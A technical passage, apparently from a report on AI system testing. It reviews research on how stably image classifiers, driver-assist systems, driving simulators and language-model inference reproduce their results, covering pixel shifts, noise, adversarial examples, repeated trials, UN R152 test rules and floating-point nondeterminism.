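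Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the test on larger and newer networks with a more realistic shift. They moved a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel picture, so that one column of pixels left the view and a new one entered on the other side, as happens when a camera turns slightly. For DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, a random one-pixel move changed the label of 2.4% of pictures. For 6.6% of pictures, at least one possible one-pixel move changed the label. The older ResNet-50 had rates of 5.5% and 13.6%. The paper's headline figure of about 40% is how often the worst one-pixel move changes which other picture the network's internal description matches most closely. That matters to engineers who build other software on the description, but it is not a rate of wrong labels.

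*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) used real video instead of artificially shifted images. The researchers picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side, a span of about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people compared the nearby frames with the chosen one and discarded about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because the scene had visibly changed or the label was wrong. The study tested more than 45 classifiers and counted a classifier as correct on a video only if it got every remaining frame right. Under this rule, median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. The most accurate network on the first collection fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. Object detectors lost about as much accuracy, and some of their errors were in locating the object as well as identifying it.

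Those drops count a whole video as failed if any one of about 20 frames is wrong, so they are not per-frame rates. In an earlier experiment, Gu and colleagues instead tested one frame at a fixed time offset, and the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy at offsets of up to 0.3 seconds. For a landing system, the per-frame figure is relevant to how many frames the software must do without, and the worst-of-20 figure to how often a short stretch of the approach contains at least one miss.

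### Newer models

Recent tests have concentrated on vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested seven such models on questions with short fixed answers, using each picture and 27 altered versions of it. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. Its probability for "yes" swung widely from one shift to the next, so the changed answer was not just the result of a slight change between two almost equally likely answers.

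*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on about 14,000 samples with Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer and smaller model. The next table compares the shift results.

| Model | Shift | Answers changed per shift | Pictures changed by at least one shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 1 pixel, realistic | 5.6% | 14.6% | Shifman and Weiss |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1 pixel, realistic | 2.1% | 5.7% | Shifman and Weiss |
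| DINOv2 | 1 pixel, realistic | 2.4% | 6.6% | Shifman and Weiss |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 to 16 pixels, cyclic | 6% | 17% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4 to 16 pixels, cyclic | 8% | 19% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 to 16 pixels, cyclic | 7% | 17% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | cyclic | 6.2% | 16.8% | Wani and colleagues |

In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge, which does not happen in a camera. The tasks also differ, so readers cannot use the table to rank the first three models against the rest. The table is also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have several successors and their figures come from only 560 pictures. Increasing model size alone may not improve stability. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no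 more stable, although Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the smaller of two Qwen models was less stable.

Comparing the two percentage columns shows that flips cluster on a minority of pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted each picture by eight different amounts. If every picture had the same 6% chance of a flip at each shift, nearly 40% of pictures would flip at least once. Only 17% did, and those pictures flipped at about a third of all shifts. A system with an average flip probability of 6% can therefore be steady on most inputs and erratic on a few.

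Average accuracy can hide how often outputs change. When Wani and colleagues shifted images, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right. These changes nearly cancel in the accuracy figure, even though more than 1,300 answers changed.

Changes to a network's design can remove much of this sensitivity. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) modifies a small vision transformer so that its output depends less on where the image falls on the pixel grid. The original kept its label under 83.7% of random cyclic shifts and the modified version under 99.2%, with nearly the same accuracy. However, robustness to cyclic shifts may not fully extend to realistic ones. Shifman and Weiss had earlier tested a network built to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, and for 2.7% of pictures some realistic one-pixel shift still changed its label.

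### Robustness curves

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose plotting how a network's error grows with noise, which a rate at one noise level doesn't show. They add Gaussian noise to the numeric inputs, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times each input's spread, and measure the network's mean squared error over a test set. For classifiers, they use the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. They repeat this with fresh noise and record $\theta$, the error level that 95% of the repetitions stay within. The robustness curve plots $\theta$ divided by the error without noise against $\sigma$.

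The curves they measured are S-shaped, and they fit a standard growth curve, the Gompertz function:

$$g(\sigma)=d+(a-d)\,e^{-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}}.$$

Here $d$ and $a$ are the lower and upper limits, $b$ sets the steepness, and $c$ is the noise level at which the error grows fastest. They also mark the curve's "knee", the sharpest bend before the steep part, as a possible limit on acceptable noise. With noise on every pixel, the error of a handwritten-digit classifier doubled at $\sigma=0.15$, and the knee was at $\sigma=0.19$. When each pixel had a one-in-four chance of receiving noise, the error doubled at $\sigma=0.46$.

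The method needs no access to the network's internals, and an engineer can read off the noise level at which the error doubles. But Levene and Harris have tried it on only five small data sets, and their ranking index is doubtful. It ignores the limits $a$ and $d$ and compares only the shapes of the curves. It ranks a network that predicts cancer death rates as the most robust of the five and a heart-disease classifier as fourth. Yet the cancer network's error doubled at $\sigma=0.05$, a lower noise level than for any other network, while the heart-disease classifier's error had not quite doubled at $\sigma=1$. The cancer network was also tested on the 31 data points it was trained on, which probably makes its noise-free error look small and the multiples of that error look large. The multiples are still more useful to an assessor than the ranking.

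### Noise and the nearest error

The probability that noise flips a model's output is related to the input's distance from the decision boundary, and the relation is exact when the boundary is flat. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to argue that errors close to an input are unsurprising.

Suppose a picture lies at a distance $d$ from a flat boundary with nothing but errors on the far side (a half-space). Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single number, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ however many pixels the picture has. The chance of an error is therefore $p=1-\Phi(d/\sigma)$, which gives

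$$d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

At an error rate of one in a billion, the nearest error is about $6\sigma$ away, since $\Phi^{-1}(1-10^{-9})$ is about 6. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so its noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore some 65 times closer than the typical noisy copy. Errors are still rare because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

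When the noise has $\sigma=0.01$, about two and a half of the 255 steps, the nearest error is 0.06 away and typical noise has a length of 3.9. A change of length 0.06 spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by about one twenty-fifth of a step.

Real boundaries are curved, so the formula no longer fixes the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. If all the errors lay outside a sphere of radius $392\sigma$ around the picture, noise would still cause an error about once in a billion trials, but the nearest error would be 65 times farther away than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues prove that, for errors of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies, though not necessarily the clean picture, lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ of an error, provided $p$ is below one half.

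The evidence for the clean pictures is experimental. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one case, a network labeled a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of copies with noise of $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula can overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

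### What one kind of test says about the other

An adversarial example is no evidence of a high failure rate without a noise level to compare it with. The failure rate under pixel noise depends on the distance to the nearest error, measured in standard deviations of the noise ($\sigma$). If the boundary is flat, the rate is about 16% at $1\sigma$, 2.3% at $2\sigma$ and 0.13% at $3\sigma$. At $6\sigma$, a network can meet a one-in-a-billion target and still fail against anyone who looks for that error.

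A network's success under random noise is also poor evidence that no small perturbation would cause an error. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found small label-changing perturbations for 94.2% of ImageNet pictures on a ResNet50 network. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long, on each of those pictures. For 97.5% of the pictures, none of the random perturbations changed the label. In a picture of this size, a random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary typically moves the picture only about a fortieth of that distance toward or away from the boundary.

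The gap widens with the number of pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to chosen perturbations, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of input values. Sutton and colleagues saw the same tendency in experiments. On 32-by-32 pictures, with simpler two-class networks, random perturbations ten times as long as the chosen ones flipped about 40% of the vulnerable pictures at least once.

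Removing nearby errors is much harder than achieving a low failure rate under noise. If the boundary is flat, developers would have to cut the error rate from one in a billion to about one in $10^{23}$ to move the nearest error from $6\sigma$ to $10\sigma$. Even then, a typical noisy copy would be nearly 40 times as far from the original picture as the nearest error. If independent pixel noise is the only change to the picture, a regulator who accepts one failure in a billion hours has no reason to ask for this improvement.

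### Variation with a pattern

In flight, haze, exposure, camera roll and compression change many pixels together, and the half-space calculation for independent noise does not cover such changes. The picture above has its nearest error at a distance of 0.06. Brightening every value by a single step moves the picture by 1.5, or 25 times as far, so the label changes if just 4% of that movement points towards the boundary. Independent noise typically has about 0.26% of its length in any given direction, and a share six times larger occurs about once in a billion draws. A brightness change always has the same direction, so if the network is weak in that direction for a given picture, it fails every time the light changes that way.

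The one-pixel shifts change between 2% and 30% of labels, although nobody chose them to cause errors. File compression can also change the output unintentionally. Ford and colleagues tested a network on pictures with the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It got 57% right when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% on the published version of the test, which stores the pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files. People can hardly tell the two versions apart.

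Training against noise or attacks helps with some patterned changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence cut flips under noise, blur and weather changes by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images, even though attackers had already defeated it. In the video test by Shankar and colleagues, an attack-resistant network did about three percentage points better than others of similar accuracy.

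Training against noise or attacks makes other patterned changes more harmful. Ford and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures raised its accuracy under shot noise from 59% to 85%. But its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% under the strongest loss of contrast, and from 77% to 24% in the thickest artificial fog. With attack-resistant training, accuracy fell less, to 55% under the contrast loss and 44% in the fog. An engineer who compared the three networks on pixel noise alone would choose the noise-trained one, which would be the worst of them for a landing in haze.

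## Repeating a trial in the physical world and in simulation

When a test crew flies the same approach twice and the detector finds the runway only once, the crew has to decide whether the two results conflict or are both normal for this detector.

### What counts as repeating a test

The international vocabulary of measurement, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Both are kinds of measurement precision, which is how closely repeated results agree. *Measurement repeatability* is precision under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, in which the same or similar objects are measured repeatedly over a short time with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. *Measurement reproducibility* is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM adds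 that a specification should list which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical.

Ten approaches by one crew in one aircraft on one afternoon test the detector's repeatability. Approaches by a second crew, with another camera at another airport, test its reproducibility. Results can be both repeatable and reproducible and still be wrong.

Suppose a system succeeds in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. Two runs then have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 32% at $p=0.8$ and reaches its maximum of 50% at $p=0.5$.

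Since a fixed network is deterministic, the randomness behind $p$ comes from the inputs. Each run produces a slightly different image because the amount of light reaching the sensor varies, the aircraft is a few centimetres off its previous path, and the shutter opens a few milliseconds earlier. If a decision boundary separates some of these images from others, some runs succeed and others fail. This is the same effect that the flip probability measures, but with real reruns instead of artificial noise.

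Moving vehicles add feedback. A missed frame can change the steering, which moves the camera and alters every frame after it.

### One network, five phones

Photographing a motionless object twice is close to a pure test of repeatability. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart, without touching the phone in between. MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, labelled one picture "water bottle" and the other "bubble", although the two look identical to the eye.

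One study's main experiment used five different phones mounted in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed them from five angles. The same MobileNetV2 network classified all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the images, it was right on at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong on another's.

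That figure counts an image if any of the five phones differs from the rest. The phones split one against four or two against three on each such image, so a randomly chosen pair disagrees on 40% to 60% of them, or roughly 6% to 10% of all images. Repeat photographs from a single phone disagreed much less often, so reproducibility was worse than repeatability.

To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues took raw photographs from two of the phones and varied one processing step at a time:

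| What varied | Accuracy | Images right in one version and wrong in another |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three settings) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (four formats) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Software that turns raw sensor data into a picture (two programs) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |

They also ran the network on identical image files on all five phones and found no evidence that the processors or operating systems contributed much. Most of the variation therefore came from the steps that produce the picture.

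Much of the disagreement still came from the network. Cidon and colleagues retrained it to tolerate differences between phones, which cut the disagreement by up to about 75%. Those differences had not changed, so the improvement came from making the network less brittle.

### Three cars, ten runs each

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) rented three 2018 Tesla Model 3 cars in North Carolina and put each through the same tests ten times for *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*. The cars' Autopilot system uses neural networks to process camera images and other sensor data.

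In one test on a closed track, a painted line directed the car out of its lane, and a row of cones blocked the lane farther on. Cars 1 and 3 each avoided the cones in all ten runs, but the driver had to steer Car 2 away every time. The alarm was less consistent than the steering, sounding in six of ten runs in Car 1, three in Car 2 and seven in Car 3.

In a second test, the driver nudged the wheel so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road. The car should have steered itself back. In half of the 28 usable runs it neither steered nor sounded an alarm. This happened in three of ten runs with Car 1, six of ten with Car 2 and five of eight with Car 3.

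A third test examined when Autopilot would issue a takeover request to the driver. The cars entered two sharp curves at 35 miles an hour after the lane markings had ended. The first request came in one of three areas, centred about 37, 205 and 380 metres after the start of the first curve. Every run began at the same place and speed, yet Car 2 made its first request in the earliest area five times and in the last area five times. The second request followed ten seconds after the first, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 seconds across all three cars, though Car 2 skipped it once. A simple timer probably controls that interval, whereas the first request depends on the system's tracking of the lane. Most of the variation in this test therefore came from perception rather than the alert sequence. All 30 runs ended in a safe stop.

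The differences between the cars are harder to interpret because Car 2 had a different computer chip and all-wheel drive, and the cars ran different software versions. The study's text and appendix are inconsistent about which car ran which version.

The runs of a single car weren't identical either. The driver's nudge turned the wheel by 0.7 to 7.9 degrees, although its size did not predict the outcome. The sun also moved during the afternoon, and there was weak evidence (p = 0.06) that brightness affected where the first request came in the curves. Bauchwitz and Cummings filmed the road, the driver and the display but had no record of the cars' internal signals, so they could not show how much of the variation came from the networks.

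Cummings and Bauchwitz (2023), in *Driver Alerting in ADAS-Equipped Cars*, followed this up on a highway with two car models and looked at whether a low sun affects alerts by washing out the camera picture. A later track trial, *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025), reports 148 tests of collision warnings and automatic braking in five Model 3 cars over four calendar years. The tests used seven speeds and four kinds of target, by day and by night. If they covered all 56 combinations, there were on average fewer than three runs of each, even before dividing them among the cars. This design covers more driving conditions than the 2020 trial did but provides less evidence about repeatability.

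### Simulations that end differently

A simulator removes variation from weather, wear and human drivers, so in principle it can repeat a test exactly. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues tested this in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a game engine. They scripted the routes of cars and pedestrians, with no neural network involved, and ran each of six scenes 1,000 times.

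Chance and colleagues set a tolerance of 1 cm for repeated runs of six simulated scenes. Scenes with only pedestrians repeated to within a trillionth of a metre. When two cars passed without touching, the standard deviation of their positions reached 3 cm, and after a car hit a pedestrian it reached 59 cm. All six scenes met the tolerance only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the researchers ignored everything after a collision.

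A game engine divides its work among several processor cores. The order in which they finish can depend on what else the computer is doing, and can change the next step of the simulation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and rendering as possible causes of differences between runs. Game developers accept these differences in exchange for speed, because players don't need events to repeat exactly.

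Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three differed by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) included complete driving systems in the simulator tests they report in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran every test ten times, fixing the random seeds wherever the simulator allowed it. In one CARLA test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others. The second simulator, BeamNG, also has its own built-in driver.

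| Simulator and driving system | Lane keeping | Distance to other cars | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver alone on a one-lane road | 1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

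A test counts as changed if even one of its ten runs differs, so the chance that a single rerun gives a new result is lower than 40%. Two randomly chosen runs of a changed test disagree 20% of the time if one run differs, and 56% of the time if the runs split five to five. For Transfuser's lane keeping, two runs of the same test would therefore disagree in 8% to 22% of cases.

Transfuser uses a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands, while Pylot combines several networks with a conventional controller. Amini and colleagues attribute Transfuser's poor lane-keeping figure to this difference, since a single network may react to slight changes in the image that Pylot's controller would absorb. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Transfuser ran only 100 tests, against 1,000 for the others, and it did no worse than Pylot on the remaining three measures.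 CARLA's built-in driver, which uses no deep neural network, was less repeatable than Pylot on all four measures.

The choice of simulator had a larger and more consistent effect. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios in CARLA could change their result between identical runs, while none did in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. Their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports 43.6% in CARLA and 3 scenarios in 1,000 in MetaDrive. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that changed most often in CARLA.

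A small neural network drove the car in MetaDrive, so using a network does not by itself make a test unrepeatable. But that network received simulated laser distances instead of camera images, and MetaDrive has no pedestrians. The good result may be partly due to easier tests as well as a steadier simulator.

### Locating the source of the variation

Recording the data passed between the parts of a system can show where two runs begin to differ. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Separate modules in Apollo detect obstacles, predict their movements and plan the car's path, exchanging messages as they run. The planning module is deterministic, so the same messages always produce the same path. But each module runs on its own schedule, so the planner may use the latest position of another car in one run and a slightly older position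 in the next.

In one scenario, Apollo avoided a collision in 16 of 20 simulations. In the other four, it cut off a car waiting at a traffic light and hit it. Huai and colleagues found 187 scenarios out of 6,158 in which a collision occurred in some runs but not others. Their method searches the recorded messages for the set that the planner used at each step, then feeds that set to the planner again. It reliably reproduced the faulty planning decisions behind 658 collisions, including some that might not have appeared in a rerun of the whole simulation.

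An aircraft team can apply the same idea to a runway detector by saving the camera frames from every approach. If the detector misses the runway in one saved frame but finds it in a nearly identical one, and both results stay the same each time the team replays the frames, the detector is brittle at that point. If the results change during replay, the team should look for timing faults, random numbers in the software or differences in arithmetic between processors. If the two frames differ visibly, the team may not have repeated the approach as closely as it thought.

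Many testers have thrown out tests that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead discusses running each test in two simulators and putting more trust in the results on which the simulators agree.

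Both approaches risk hiding real failures. Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten reruns for each of 40 tests whose results varied between runs and found a physically impossible event, such as a street disappearing, in only one. The rest showed unstable control or ordinary differences in driving. A test that a car passes only some of the time may be the best evidence that the car has little room for error in that situation.

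### How many runs a verdict needs

Apollo avoided the collision in 80% of its simulations. Suppose a car has exactly that success rate, and a rule requires it to succeed in at least five of seven runs. If the runs are independent, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^k(1-p)^{7-k},$$

where $p=0.8$ is the success rate and $k$ is the number of successful runs. The three terms are 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, so the car passes about 85% of the time. Two laboratories that both follow the rule correctly will reach opposite verdicts with a probability of $2\times0.85\times0.15$, or about 25%.

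More runs help only if the car's true success rate is some distance from the pass mark. In the next table, the pass mark stays at five sevenths, or about 71%, while the number of runs increases.

| True success rate | Chance of passing 5 of 7 | Laboratories disagree (5 of 7) | Laboratories disagree (15 of 21) | Laboratories disagree (50 of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 49% | 32% | 6% |
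| 70% | 65% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 80% | 85% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| 90% | 97% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

For the 80% car, ten times as many runs reduce the disagreement from 25% to 6%. For the 70% car they don't help, because its success rate is almost exactly at the pass mark and its chance of passing stays close to 50%. As a rule of thumb, if the success rate is half as far from the pass mark, a tester needs four times as many runs for an equally reliable verdict.

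The seven-run rule is also lenient. A car that succeeds in 60% of runs still passes the test 42% of the time. Requiring success in all seven runs would cut this to about 3%, but a car that succeeds in 90% of runs would then fail the test more than half the time.

A few runs may not even reveal that a result varies. Amini and colleagues looked for tests whose scores varied noticeably over ten runs. With CARLA's built-in driver, the first two runs showed this variation in only 37% of these tests, and the first five showed it in 75%.

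All these calculations assume independent runs with a constant success rate, an assumption that failed badly in the Tesla trial with the cones. Across the three cars, 20 of 30 runs (67%) succeeded, and a car with that success rate would pass the seven-run rule a little more than half the time. But Cars 1 and 3 succeeded every time and Car 2 never did, so each car would have received the same verdict at every attempt. Two laboratories would have disagreed only if they had tested different cars. Whatever caused the difference between the cars, more runs in Car 1 would not have helped predict Car 2's results.

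### Repeated runs in vehicle rules

UN Regulation 152 sets the approval requirements for automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans. Its drafters have dealt with inconsistent test runs in several steps. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2019), a page in an online archive of vehicle rules, lists a December 2019 proposal on the robustness of the braking systems and the uncertainties of the test method.

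OICA, the international association of carmakers, supported a proposed paragraph 6.10 that would have judged a system statistically by its unsuccessful tests. According to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles first deleted the paragraph and decided to reconsider it at the next session. Amendments on this subject entered into force on 3 January 2021. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), one of them was meant to make the test procedure more robust, and it covers how many runs a test needs and how testers analyse failures.

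The number of runs and the treatment of failures can change a verdict considerably. For example, a car that succeeds in 80% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a test that requires two successful runs and allows a third attempt after one failure. Without the third attempt, its chance is 64%. If the car has to pass ten such scenarios, its chance of passing them all is 33% with the extra attempts and about 1% without them.

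An extra attempt is fair if the first failure came from the test setup, for instance because a dummy target was out of place. If the car is brittle, the extra attempt hides some of the failures that the test is meant to find. Analyzing each failure helps an assessor tell these cases apart, if someone recorded enough data during the run.

India does not apply Regulation 152 directly, but its Automotive Industry Standards Committee (2026) drew on it for a national emergency-braking standard. The standard adds that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off. Testing this requires repeating harmless situations as well as dangerous ones.

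Repeated runs of one car don't show whether other cars of the same model behave the same way. In 2020, Bauchwitz and Cummings reviewed protocols from the US road safety agency and the American insurers' institute, as well as European and Korean protocols. None of the protocols included guidance on choosing cars so that the results would hold despite differences in equipment, configuration and wear.

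### Fixing every condition

A laboratory could avoid most of these disagreements by fixing every condition of the test. Apollo's planner repeats its decisions when given the same saved messages, and CARLA on a lightly loaded computer repeats a run to within a centimetre until something collides. A detector on a bench gives the same output each time it processes a saved frame, apart from possible differences in arithmetic. This repeatability helps an engineer find a fault and confirm that a correction works.

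Replaying a recorded trial is much less valuable as evidence that a system is ready for use. If a team films one approach and replays it 1,000 times, the identical results amount to a single observation at one point in the operational design domain. They can't show whether the detector would fail in slightly thicker haze.

In the BeamNG simulator, with the same driver, only 1% of the lane-keeping tests changed their result when the car was alone on a one-lane road, compared with 67% in a small town with other traffic. But a test simplified to an empty road cannot show whether the car avoids other vehicles.

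In May 2022 the European Commission proposed widening the tests under Regulation 152 so that laboratories could try any speed within the prescribed range and any conditions within those specified. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2022) notes that laboratories could also check whether a car unreasonably changes its braking strategy, or switches the system off, in other conditions. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a system to a few known test points, but two laboratories might choose different points and reach different verdicts on the same car.

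Simulated trials can be both varied and repeatable. Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish deliberate randomness, such as unpredictable traffic, from the accidental kind that comes from a game engine. A tester can control the deliberate kind with a seed, a starting number that fixes all the random choices in a run. Running a thousand seeds gives different combinations of haze, light and traffic, and if the simulator is otherwise deterministic, anyone can rerun a trial in which the system failed. A crew can't recreate yesterday's haze on a real runway, so it has to measure the conditions of each approach and save the frames.

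## Recomputing and retraining the same network

Repeating a test with a saved camera frame rules out changes in the weather, but the network can still give a different output on a different computer. After a software update, the detector in the aircraft may be a newly trained network that shares only its design and most of its training pictures with the one that passed the test.

### Why the order of addition matters

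Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, includes 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

$$(0.0016+0.0027)+1\;\to\;1.0078\qquad\text{but}\qquad(0.0016+1)+0.0027\;\to\;1 .$$

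In the first sum, the small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just over half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second, the computer adds each small number to 1 separately, and rounding removes it. In the 32-bit format FP32, whose steps are about 65,000 times finer, both orders give the same result.

Every score in a neural network comes from long chains of such sums. Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many small processors and combine the partial sums. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of these processors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes this explanation. When the company's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got the same bits every time.

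Batch size is one proposed explanation for why the same network can give different outputs for the same input. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently for small and large batches. Users cannot see how many other requests are in the batch, so the variation looks random to them.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, similarly found that results were identical to the last bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs all stayed the same. Two cards of the same model gave the same results, and the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference. The exceptions were a few routines for integer weights, in which the processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Major updates to the mathematical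 libraries shifted a network's internal values by 1% to 5%.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every bit of a language model's calculation as performed on several types of GPU. The rounding differences between computers are therefore predictable, at least for someone who knows the hardware and software in detail.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

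Rounding differences rarely matter when the margin is wide, but they can change the output near a decision boundary. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and without random sampling it always picks the most probable one. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the second run chose "have" instead of "know". Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two runs continued from different texts after that.

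Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times without random sampling. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

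Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models of seven to eight billion weights on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy in BF16 on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, about what a coin toss on each problem would produce. The two models that do not write long reasoning had standard deviations of less than two points.

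On a larger set of mathematics problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by about one percentage point between setups, although the text of more than 90% of its answers differed. As with shifted images, changes in individual outputs mostly cancelled out in the average.

With FP32 arithmetic, only 2.2% of those answers differed, and the spread on the competition problems fell to zero. Finer rounding makes a changed token less likely but can't rule it out, and FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 for each calculation. This method needs 34% less memory than using FP32 throughout, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

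### Making the results identical

The fix from Thinking Machines Lab keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 seconds without it.

Estimates of the overhead of repeatable computation vary widely. *LLM-42* describes a server whose output rate fell by 56% when a single request in the batch needed a repeatable result, because every other request had to use the slower routines too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from routines that its developers wrote for both training and use.

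Widely used software still does not guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, in two configurations each. They varied the batch, how the software divided the prompt and its reuse of stored results. Three of the four configurations always gave identical scores with one model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with another. The researchers then built their own program, with computer-checked proofs that such variations cannot change the scores. It gave identical results in all 5,488 comparisons, but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

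Two programs can also each be repeatable and still disagree with each other. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, compared two interchangeable GPU routines that use 8-bit integers. Integer sums are exact in any order, so the routines could differ only in the scaling and rounding that follow. Those differences changed the generated text on all eight prompts, for each of three model sizes. When Chen restricted the scale factors to powers of two, which normally multiply without rounding, the two routines produced identical text in every case, with little effect on how well the models predicted text.

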